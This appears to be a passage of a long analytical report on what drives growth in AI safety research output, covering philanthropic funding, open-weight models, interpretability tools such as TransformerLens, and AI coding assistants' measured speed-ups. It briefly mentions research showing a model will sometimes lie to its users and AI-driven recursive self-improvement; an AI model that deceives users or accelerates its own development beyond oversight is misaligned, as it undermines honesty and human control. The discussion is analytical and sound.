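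Together these six rise from $535 million to $1.75 billion. Coefficient, whose money comes mostly from a Facebook fortune, accounts for about half of the increase. The OpenAI Foundation, which owes its wealth to an AI company, accounts for a fifth. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on AI companies' valuations. That seems right as a forecast for 2027, but up to 2026 persuasion probably did more than wealth to increase funding.

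Expected wealth can affect spending before anyone receives it. Coefficient Giving says it is enlarging the field now partly so that organisations will be ready to use the new donors' money. Fortunes also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of research tools. The effective altruism movement, which is behind much of this giving, learned this from the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried, which Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) recalls.

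### Some support comes with the model

Companies sometimes offer research support around the time they release a model. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 per project in credits for Tinker, its fine-tuning service, to study the safety of open-weight models. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) begins by mentioning the company's recent release of two such models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Suggested projects include developing safeguards that survive later training and studying why training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave broadly.

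Suppose a university group wins compute credits, studies Inkling and publishes twice as many papers as the year before. The same company provided the credits and the new model in the same season, so either could explain the increase. Groups without credits can also download Inkling, but they are an imperfect comparison. The company chooses the winners, presumably for the best proposals, and those groups might have published more even without the credits.

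### Promising results attract money

Funders look for teams that are already doing well. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) describes how Coefficient renews grants with a special focus on "ambitiously scaling-up the best performers". Redwood Research, which helped pioneer the study of AI control, received $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood's next two years, and the announcement mentions the group's track record. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is due to get $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four.

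Funders can give more to teams they expect to progress, so progress can cause funding rather than result from it. In a hypothetical field of twenty teams, each publishes ten papers a year, and five have just found a method that will raise their output to twenty papers next year regardless of funding. A funder notices these five and doubles their budgets, but the extra money has no effect. A year later, the five teams have doubled their output and the others have not. An analyst comparing the two groups would estimate an elasticity of output with respect to funding of one, although the true elasticity is zero.

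The usual precaution is to check whether the funded teams were already pulling ahead before the grant. Here this check would show no difference, because all twenty teams published ten papers that year. The funder knew more than the publication record showed, which is realistic, since lukeprog counts access to private information about grantees among Coefficient's advantages.

Funding teams for their recent success can also make the money look useless. Suppose the five teams were lucky and wrote twenty papers in one year instead of their usual ten, and the funder then doubled their budgets. Without the grant, they would have returned to ten papers the next year. With it, they write twelve. The grant added two papers, but output still fell from twenty to twelve after the funder awarded it.

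Sometimes the money clearly comes first. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, received its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019, when it was a side project run by students, so a string of successes can't have attracted that grant. The programme now takes around 100 scholars at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. But Berger presents MATS as an early bet that paid off, and a fair estimate of funding's effect would also have to include early bets that failed.

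### One grant that buys everything

In July 2026 Coefficient made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to Resolution. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the nonprofit's founding to June 2026. Resolution combines theory and experiment to find better reasons for trusting an AI system before anyone builds it.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". The money will pay for researchers, at salaries well above the nonprofit norm, and for processors to run small and medium-sized experiments. It will also pay for heavy use of AI models, which will do part of the reasoning. A small share will go to researchers outside Resolution.

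Resolution's case illustrates nearly every link between AI progress and funding. In its launch announcement, Resolution argued that the time was right because coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025 and models had begun to make progress in research mathematics. When it announced the grant, it added that safety funding was growing and that money from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's listing might soon follow. If its first results are good, it hopes to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million.

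The funding terms also link headcount to compute. If Resolution hires well, it can more easily unlock money it can spend on compute, so the two will tend to rise together. If it hires badly, both may stay low.

Resolution aims for 40 to 80 full-time staff after two years, which looks like an increase of 7 to 13 per cent on the estimated total of about 600 technical safety researchers in 2025. But its founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, another alignment nonprofit, so not all of its staff are additions to the field. The founders concede that their recruiting may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. If Resolution has a major result in 2028, it should be compared with what the same people would have done in their old jobs, using the models of 2028.

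### The causes as a diagram

In the lines below, an arrow means "affects":

- better models → funders' expectations → funding
- better models → donors' wealth → funding
- better models → free credits → compute
- funding → researchers, compute and new tools → output
- better models → output
- a team's promise → funding
- a team's promise → output

A funder wants to know about the fourth line, but a plain comparison of funding with output also picks up an indirect connection. It runs from funding back through expectations or wealth to better models, and then forward to output. Statisticians call this a backdoor path. An analyst can close it by comparing teams that had equally good models at the time. In principle, she could instead compare cases in which funders had the same expectations and wealth, but that would not account for the free credits.

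Neither comparison controls for how promising a team is. Two groups can use identical models in the same month and still differ in the quality of their unpublished ideas, and the funder may have noticed the difference. If a grant paid for some of a team's tools, those tools are mediators, and holding them fixed removes part of the grant's effect.

### How long money takes to become a paper

Dates can rule out some explanations. In the count of conference papers, ICLR and ICML had 999 safety papers in 2026. ICLR takes submissions the previous autumn and ICML in late January, so researchers had written nearly all of those papers before a 2026 grant could reach them. Coefficient's $352 million in August came after both conferences had met.

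Even a quick grant can take about two years to lead to a published paper. Suppose a funder commits money in March 2026 and a new researcher starts a twelve-month project in September. She finishes in September 2027, just in time to submit to ICLR, and the paper appears in spring 2028. Twelve months is within the range of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, which offered to fund projects "typically lasting 6-24 months", according to Granted AI's listing.

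There can also be a delay before anyone commits the money. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new funding might take years to deploy because there are so few grantmakers, and lukeprog writes that having one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions unspent for another year. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten replied that he could name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million each straight away. lukeprog answered that some good groups are waiting for staff to look into their requests, which tends to support both views. Long delays aren't inevitable, since Resolution went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks.

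Funding for compute produces results sooner than funding for hiring. A team that already has its staff can use compute credits the day they arrive and post results within months, so 2026 funding will have produced some 2026 papers, mostly outside the big conferences.

The three conferences accepted 744 safety papers in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, and their deadlines fell between October 2024 and May 2025. Coefficient gave technical safety $46 million in 2024 and didn't issue its call for proposals until early 2025, so its big increase came too late to explain most of those papers. Other funders, universities and companies may have paid for more of them, but the timing is consistent with better chatbots attracting researchers before they attracted philanthropists.

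Annual totals also blur the timing because they record commitments. Epoch's $68 million is about $23 million a year for three years, but all of it could count toward the 2026 total. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, a January 2026 announcement by an AI safety research group, describes commitments made in 2025 that would pay for a later expansion. An analyst with only commitment data will see inputs jump a year or more before anyone spends the money.

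However, people can respond to funding before it arrives. A doctoral student who hears in July 2026 that Resolution plans to employ up to 80 people may switch to alignment theory that month. If she publishes in December, the grant will have influenced her paper without paying for it, and she will not appear in any funder's records.

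## How much of the output depends on open-weight models and shared software?

Alignment researchers get some of their most useful inputs for free. Meta, Alibaba and other companies publish the weights (the numbers a model learns during training) of many of their language models, and small teams publish software for studying these models. Headcounts and grant totals include neither, so an analyst who looks only at people and money will attribute to them any progress that came from the free models and software.

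### What weights allow

A company's interface lets a researcher send text to a model and read the reply. With the weights on her own machine, she can also read the model's activations, the values it computes between input and reply, and change them to see what happens. She can retrain the model on any data, by any method. Because her copy never changes, another team can repeat the experiment years later on the same model.

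Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, looked for published research that needed access to model weights. They found 258 papers from 2019 to 2024, of which about two thirds retrained a model and 27 per cent examined its internals. In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing but write prompts and study the replies. Some companies offer retraining through their interfaces but reveal little about the process. The sample can't show what share of research needs weights, because it starts from well-cited papers that name a model in the title or abstract.

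Some alignment work needs only an interface to a model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, accept closed models for existence proofs, so one good transcript is enough to show that a model will sometimes lie to its users. They rule out closed models entirely for mechanistic interpretability, and they doubt that anyone can reliably repeat measurements on them. Scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions, and both of those versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available.

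In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing and found that 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A third of those papers used at least one model that its maker had shut down by June 2026.

### How many papers need them?

Dong and colleagues report that 53.6 per cent of language-processing papers since 2023 used at least one open-weight language model. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles from all the sciences. Among articles from the first half of 2026 that used language models, 44 per cent of those with a single model family used an open-weight one, and 87 per cent of those with several families included at least one open-weight family.

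Neither study is about alignment. In the three-conference count, 657 of 2,328 safety papers (28 per cent) concern interpretability, and most interpretability work needs access to a model's internals. Researchers on other agendas also retrain open models, some far more than others. A reasonable guess is that between a quarter and a half of safety papers needed weights that someone else had published. Some interpretability researchers train their own small networks, so the figure could be lower.

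The field would lose much less than that if any one release had never happened. Meta's models appear in two thirds of the open-weight papers that Dong and colleagues found, but the typical paper in that group tests three open models, and researchers switch when a better one becomes available. Dunivin found that, among papers comparing several model families, the share using Meta's Llama fell from 59 per cent in 2024 to 41 per cent in 2026, while the share using Alibaba's Qwen reached 62 per cent. Without Llama, many researchers would have used another open model or waited some months for one, which they could not have done if no company had published weights.

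Interpretability researchers have also made little use of the newest models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 interpretability papers and noted the largest open model each one studied. In 60.6 per cent of the papers since February 2023, that model scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25 per cent, although much better open models were available by then.

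Open weights alone can't easily explain the growth in safety papers. OpenAI released GPT-2, still a favourite of interpretability researchers, in 2019, when the three conferences accepted nine safety papers. Weights that were already available could have been necessary for the later growth without causing it. The change for people studying small models was that the models became easier to work with.

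### How TransformerLens works

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens, a free library for mechanistic interpretability, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to work independently. Anthropic had an internal tool, Garcon, for looking inside models, but outside the company Nanda was "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling", as he writes on the TransformerLens project page. There was plenty of good software for training and running models, but very little for studying their internal workings. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the repository to 26 August 2022.

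A user loads a model with one line of code. The original version of the library rebuilt each model in a single standard layout, so that code written for one model would also work on another. A second command runs text through the model and caches each activation under a name that gives its type and layer.

The library also puts a "hook point" around every activation. The user writes a short function that receives the current value and returns a different one, which the model then uses instead. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* uses a hook to set the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) in GPT-2's first layer to zero. The model's prediction error on a sentence rises from 3.999 to 4.117, so the head was helping slightly.

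Activation patching, a technique from work by Kevin Meng and David Bau, uses both operations to find where a model stores a particular piece of information. The notebook gives GPT-2 a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store, ending with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the correct next word is "John". In a second, "corrupted" prompt, John gives the milk, and the correct next word becomes "Mary".

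The experiment measures the model's score for John minus its score for Mary. It comes to 4.276 on the first prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one, so GPT-2 gets both right. The user caches the activations from the first prompt and then runs the corrupted prompt again, replacing the activation at one layer and one word with its counterpart from the cache. If the model now leans back toward John, that activation carried information about who was giving the milk. The notebook rates each replacement by

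recovery = (patched difference − corrupted difference) ÷ (original difference − corrupted difference)

A replacement that leaves the answer unchanged scores 0, and one that fully restores John scores 1. The denominator is 7.014, so a patched difference of 0.769 would score 0.5.

Repeating this for every layer and every word takes about 200 short runs. In the early layers, only the giver's name matters, as expected, since it is the only word that differs. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the last word, where the model uses it to produce its answer. A student can run all of this in a free online notebook.

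She could also do it without the library, because PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, has its own hooks. In one comparison by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, changing three neurons takes six lines of ordinary PyTorch and three lines in their library, nnsight. That saves very little typing. The larger benefit is probably that she doesn't have to learn each model's internal layout or hunt for bugs in her own code, but nobody seems to have measured it.

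### How widely do researchers use it?

An older description of TransformerLens on Ecosyste.ms lists more than 50 supported models. Version 2 supported about 200, and the current version supports over 9,000. Most of that increase came with a redesign announced in April 2026 in Larson's *TransformerLens 3.0*. Developers used to rewrite every type of model by hand, so support for new models lagged behind the field. The new version wraps existing code from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and needs only one adapter for each architecture.

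The number of supported models exaggerates how much the tool improved between versions 2 and 3. That number rose 45-fold, while coverage of architectures roughly doubled, from about two dozen model families at version 2's launch to 48 architectures in version 3. Someone who studies Llama gains little from being able to load several hundred variants of it. The redesign also arrived far too late to explain the conference papers of 2024.

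Over 500 public code repositories depended on TransformerLens in 2025, according to a commenter on Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding*, a page where the maintainers asked for donations. They include repositories from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. On the same page, Callum McDougall called the library invaluable for creating ARENA, a course that trains people in alignment engineering. Both were arguing for donations, though anyone can check the repositories. The library's gallery lists eight pieces of research, starting with a paper by Nanda and colleagues that ICLR 2023 selected as a spotlight.

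DepScope's *transformer_lens* puts downloads of the library at 19,775 a week in April 2026. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so that figure can't be the number of users. GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark, show the trend better. The project had 954 stars in May 2024 and 1,418 four months later, according to Snyk's *transformer-lens*. Interest was evidently still spreading two years after the launch, so the launch date is a poor guide to when the library had its effect.

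### Other tools, and who paid for them

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built nnsight for models too large for most researchers to run. Just loading a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of graphics memory. With nnsight, a researcher describes an experiment in code and sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large models loaded and lets many people share them. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart and notes that most other tools require researchers to host the models themselves, which small groups often can't afford. NDIF therefore provides compute as well as software, so a university group can run bigger experiments without changing its own compute budget.

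Gemma Scope is also partly a donation of compute. Google DeepMind trained sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models and released them so that others could study the features without paying for the training. The second edition covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. If a doctoral student uses these autoencoders to write a paper, the paper counts as her university's output even though Google paid for the training compute.

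The table sorts these tools from the point of view of a philanthropist who wants to know what grants to alignment researchers achieved. Tools the grants paid for are mediators, and the rest are confounders.

| Tool | What it provides | Who made or paid for it | Role for a philanthropist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma | Model weights | Companies | Confounder |
| TransformerLens | Access to activations | Nanda, then volunteers and small donors | Partly mediator |
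| SAELens | Training of sparse autoencoders | Joseph Bloom and David Chanin, probably with some grant money | Probably mediator |
| Neuronpedia | A website for browsing features | Johnny Lin, probably with some grant money | Probably mediator |
| nnsight and NDIF | Experiments on shared large models | A team led from Northeastern University | Probably confounder |
| Gemma Scope | Ready-trained sparse autoencoders | Google DeepMind | Confounder |
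| LM Transparency Tool | Interactive views of a model's workings | Mostly Meta | Confounder |
| Inspect | Software for testing models | UK AI Security Institute | Confounder |

Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced the LM Transparency Tool. Three of the paper's four authors worked at Meta.

The entries in the last column depend on the question being asked. If the question is what *all* safety researchers contributed, Gemma Scope is a mediator, because the Google DeepMind interpretability researchers who built it are part of the safety headcount. Inspect is also a mediator if the question is what British public spending on AI safety achieved, because that spending funded it.

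Tools also build on one another, so they are harder to sort than the table suggests. SAELens began as an extension of TransformerLens. The library nnterp (Dumas, 2025) adds a standard interface to nnsight, which runs each model exactly as its makers wrote it but leaves users to handle the models' different layouts. Dumas's affiliations include the training programme MATS, which has received money from Open Philanthropy. If a grant supported his work, nnterp is a mediator built on nnsight, which is probably a confounder. Removing nnsight's contribution from the output would also remove nnterp's.

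The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that open weights also broaden the pool of people able to study a model. Some of those people become safety researchers. Published weights can therefore raise both headcount and output per head, which a simple subtraction would miss. A regression of output on headcount would attribute both effects to the researchers.

### What happened before the 2024 jump

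Safety papers at the three conferences more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. Researchers submitted the 2024 papers between late September 2023 and May 2024, so anything that helped produce a paper had to come before its submission. The dates for most of the models below come from Miller and colleagues and from Dunivin, and the years for many of the tools come from *Interpreto* (2025), which introduces another library of this kind.

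| Period | Models | Tools | Publicity and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Dec 2022 | ChatGPT (Nov) | TransformerLens (Aug) | Collapse of FTX, whose founder funded safety work (Nov) |
| Jan–Aug 2023 | Llama (Feb), GPT-4 (Mar), Falcon (Jun), Llama 2 (Jul) | | Open letter calling for a pause in AI development (Mar); OpenAI announces a large alignment team (Jul) |
| Sep–Dec 2023 | Qwen (Sep), Mistral (Oct) | | UK summit on AI safety (Nov); OpenAI offers $10 million in alignment grants (Dec) |
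| Jan–Apr 2024 | Gemma (Feb), Claude 3 (Mar), Llama 3 and Phi-3 (Apr) | | |
| May–Aug 2024 | | Inspect (May), nnsight paper and Gemma Scope (Jul), LM Transparency Tool (Aug) | |

Seventeen developments could plausibly have increased output, not counting the collapse of FTX, which should have reduced it. Eight came before September 2023, eight came between then and the end of April 2024, and the other, Neuronpedia, dates from 2023. Some arrived in the same month, which makes their effects hard to separate. For example, Llama 2 and OpenAI's announcement both came in July 2023. Either could have prompted a researcher to start a project that August, and monthly data would not show which.

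The dates rule out Gemma Scope, the LM Transparency Tool and the published version of nnsight, which all appeared after the last deadline. Llama 3 and Phi-3 came out about a month before it, which left little time for a new project. The December grants could have helped only people whose projects were already well under way.

There is also reason to doubt that open weights explain most of the jump. They helped nearly everyone in machine learning, as the language-processing figures show. If they had helped all topics equally, safety's share of accepted papers would have stayed the same, but it rose from 1.5 to 4.2 per cent. To explain that rise, open weights would have to help safety research much more than the average topic, which is possible given how much of it examines models' internals. But the surveyed interpretability papers mostly studied weak models, so the newest weights can't have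 helped that work as much as their release dates suggest. Publicity seems a better explanation for a sudden change in what people chose to study, with weights and tools making it easier to act on that choice.

The timing of TransformerLens's release matches the jump less closely than its popularity would suggest. It was available nine months before the last deadline for the 2023 conferences, but the jump did not come until 2024. The effect might have been delayed until courses had taught enough people to use it. But if analysts can choose any lag, they can match almost any tool from those years to the jump.

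### Do the researchers who write tools deserve the credit?

Someone might object that people write software, so TransformerLens is part of what added researchers achieve. Treating it as a separate cause would then take credit away from the people who earned it.

The objection is right about the past, as long as the headcount includes the people who wrote the tools. But the average return per researcher need not show what another researcher would add. In an invented example, 150 researchers each write one paper a year, and the field then hires 151 more. One of the new hires writes no papers but builds a library that makes everyone else 25 per cent more productive. The other 300 researchers now write 375 papers a year.

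Output rose by 225 papers, or about 1.5 per person hired, but this average describes neither the ordinary researchers nor the toolmaker. The field would produce 1.25 fewer papers without one ordinary researcher and 75 fewer without the toolmaker. The estimated elasticity of output with respect to headcount is ln(375/150) ÷ ln(301/150), or about 1.3, but hiring another 301 ordinary researchers would only double output.

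If the field then hires another 151 people and all of them do ordinary research, they add 189 papers a year. If one of them instead writes a second library, just as useful as the first but for a different job, the group adds 328, because the library also helps the 300 people already there. A forecast based on the first round of hiring would be 225 papers, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second.

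One important library from 151 hires is hardly any evidence of how likely a new hire is to write another. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average runs from 0.03 to 5.6 such libraries per 151 hires. The best defence of using the average is that nobody knows in advance who will write the next important library, so every new hire brings a small chance of one, but this would be fair only if that chance were known.

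More hiring may also produce more versions of the same tool. In spring 2023, about eight months after TransformerLens appeared, a newcomer to alignment went to an interpretability hackathon and found the available software poor. He wrote a small library and announced it that May in *nice hooks* (2023). Several other libraries for reading and changing activations followed. If TransformerLens had never existed, one of them might have taken its place, and Nanda's contribution would then be saving researchers a year or two of waiting. However, the later developers could learn from his design, so their release dates don't show when somebody would have built the first good library without him. Nanda himself could learn from Anthropic's Garcon, so some of the credit goes to Anthropic.

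The people who build and maintain research tools are not always counted as researchers. TransformerLens had 90 contributors by September 2024. Its current maintainer, Jonah Larson, had spent a decade developing business software before a former colleague introduced him to the project. Hiring one more engineer like him might help the library more than hiring another hundred alignment researchers.

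Maintaining TransformerLens cost very little compared with research budgets. The maintainers asked donors on Manifund for $13,000 to cover two months' work by two people, and estimated that $30,000 would support the library through the rest of 2025. Nanda paid for two months himself. The $30,000 is about $60 for each of the 500 repositories that used the library. It excludes earlier unpaid work, so it is a better guide to the cost of a maintainer than to the cost of creating a similar library.

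Even that labour may soon matter less, because Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft the adapter for each new architecture. He hopes to automate the job eventually.

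## How much of the output is the work of AI assistants?

Libraries like TransformerLens reduce the amount of code a researcher has to write, but an AI coding assistant can write the whole experiment. Current assistants work as agents that write code, run it, read the error messages and try again. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

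Like other tools, AI assistants raise everyone's output while the field is hiring, so a regression that omits them attributes their contribution to the new hires.

Assistants also let newcomers do work that once needed an experienced engineer, which makes the bias harder to correct. In an invented example, an assistant raises an engineer's output from 1 paper a year to 1.2, and raises the output of a newcomer who programs badly from 0.2 to 0.8. If the field hires 100 such newcomers, they write 80 papers a year with assistants and would have written 20 without them. An analyst who has read that assistants make engineers 1.2 times as productive might divide the 80 by 1.2 and credit the hires with 67 papers, which is still more than three times the 20. A funder deciding whether to hire today would want the 80, since the next newcomers will have assistants too.

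There is little evidence on how large this second effect is. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions partly to learn whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through complex work, but says it doesn't have a full answer yet. The best experiments covered only experienced programmers.

### Timing tasks with and without AI

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran those experiments. Open-source software developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers then recorded how long each one took. Random assignment controls for confounders because the same people did both sets of tasks in the same months, and neither set was harder on average.

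METR (2026) reported results from two trials. The last column of the table converts the change in time into output per hour, so 1.22 means 22 per cent more work in the same time.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
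| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

AI made these developers slower in early 2025. The later trial covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, and its developers had a median of ten years' experience. Both of its estimates point to a gain, but both intervals include zero, so the data are also consistent with no effect.

METR considers the later data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking Ubers.

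A trial can miss a large gain if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of six tasks and nine hours on each of the other four, so it saves 42 of the 100 hours. If he keeps those four tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 6 of 60 hours, or 10 per cent.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline to take part. Some developers didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of his AI-free tasks. Others ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

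For these reasons METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than it measured. That seems likely, but the argument partly assumes that the developers who stayed away were right about how much AI helps them, and developers in the first trial were badly wrong about this. They took 19 per cent longer with AI and overestimated its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, so they must have believed on average that it was saving them about a fifth of their time.

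METR is redesigning the trial and considering shorter experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. Its newer evidence comes from a survey and a long visit to Anthropic.

### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more *valuable* their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

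The numbers differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard for her data. The dashboard isn't very important to her project, and it would once have taken far too long to build.

That could produce the survey's figures. Suppose that in a 40-hour week with AI, a researcher completes experiments that would have taken her 60 hours by hand and builds dashboards that would have taken another 60. She has done 120 hours of work in 40, so she is three times as fast. If the dashboards are worth nothing, her work is only 1.5 times as valuable as a week of experiments done by hand. If an hour of manual dashboard work is worth a quarter as much as an hour of manual experiments, her work is almost 1.9 times as valuable.

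The value of research is closer to what a funder cares about than the amount produced, but a count of papers could track either. If a researcher writes up her dashboards as a second paper, her paper count grows faster than the value of her work.

All these figures are people's own estimates, so the developers' error in early 2025 is a reason to discount them. Working three times as fast means taking 67 per cent less time. If respondents overestimated the saving by 40 percentage points, as the developers did, the true saving was 27 per cent and they were 1.4 times as fast. Nobody knows whether people still misjudge AI by that much. But respondents also said, looking back, that AI had made their work in March 2025 1.3 times as valuable, and METR was then timing other programmers and finding a slowdown.

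METR is suspicious of the highest answers. Seven people reported a gain of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking this is because they know how inaccurate people's estimates can be, though they may also have overcorrected for this or have work that AI helps with less.

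The median respondent also said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This suggests they believe in the gains, though METR treats it as weak evidence. Nobody had to pay, and most of the benefit of an employee's extra work goes to the employer.

### What AI companies report

AI companies have better data on their own research, but they mostly publish data on how much of the work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, proposed figures that AI companies could publish regularly. It estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August.

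ITHome's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work. To reach this figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories of differing breadth. Claude studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February. By August it was at least collaborating on over 90 per cent, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

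Having Claude rate its own work is an obvious weakness, but even a perfect rating would not show how much more work Anthropic gets done. If the 26 per cent took no human time and AI made no difference to the rest, staff would have 74 per cent of their old work left and could get through 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much. The true gain could be higher because AI helps with much of the rest, or lower because supervision takes time and Claude may be leading work that nobody would otherwise have done.

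To measure the effect itself, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

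The factor of two is based partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. One possible reason for the 1.4 being lower is that the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look faster than it was.

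METR then had to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI, the same problem a funder of alignment research faces. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress went from one unit a year to two and AI supplied 0.8 of the added unit, progress without AI would have been 1.2 units, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. The 80 per cent figure is a guess even though METR had far better data than anyone has for alignment research as a whole.

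The timing is a reason for caution about how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. The faster growth began in October 2025, but by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led almost none of the company's research four months later. AI may have caused the acceleration by assisting with research without leading it. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

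Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic has also described its speed-up differently in public and in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public statement in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that the company might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

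The estimate is more credible because the people who made it had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, since the AI companies had been making similar claims.

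By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of Google DeepMind's own AI research and development. It added that AI was automating some parts of the work but people remained involved.

According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), AI was responsible for 91.3 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind as of September, and Anthropic and OpenAI reported shares of 80 to 90 per cent. But only 11.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's requests to merge new code were fully autonomous, meaning that a person had given instructions fewer than three times.

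The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster research goes. Huxiu cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the steps nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole process. If programming takes 30 per cent of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the other 70 per cent remains, so her output rises to at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times what it was. If programming takes half her time, her output can at most double. Writing code faster also doesn't shorten a training run that takes months.

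On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious than the October report. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes him as calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. Both statements can be true if AI now helps with every model but something else still determines the overall pace. The interview also came later, and a company has more reason to talk up its progress in an interview than in a safety report.

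### From a gain per person to a return on headcount

An analyst who knew how much AI assistants add to output could correct her estimate of the effect of adding researchers. Suppose a hypothetical field's headcount doubles and its output triples while compute stays the same. The uncorrected elasticity of output with respect to headcount is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or 1.58, which suggests that researchers become more productive as their number grows.

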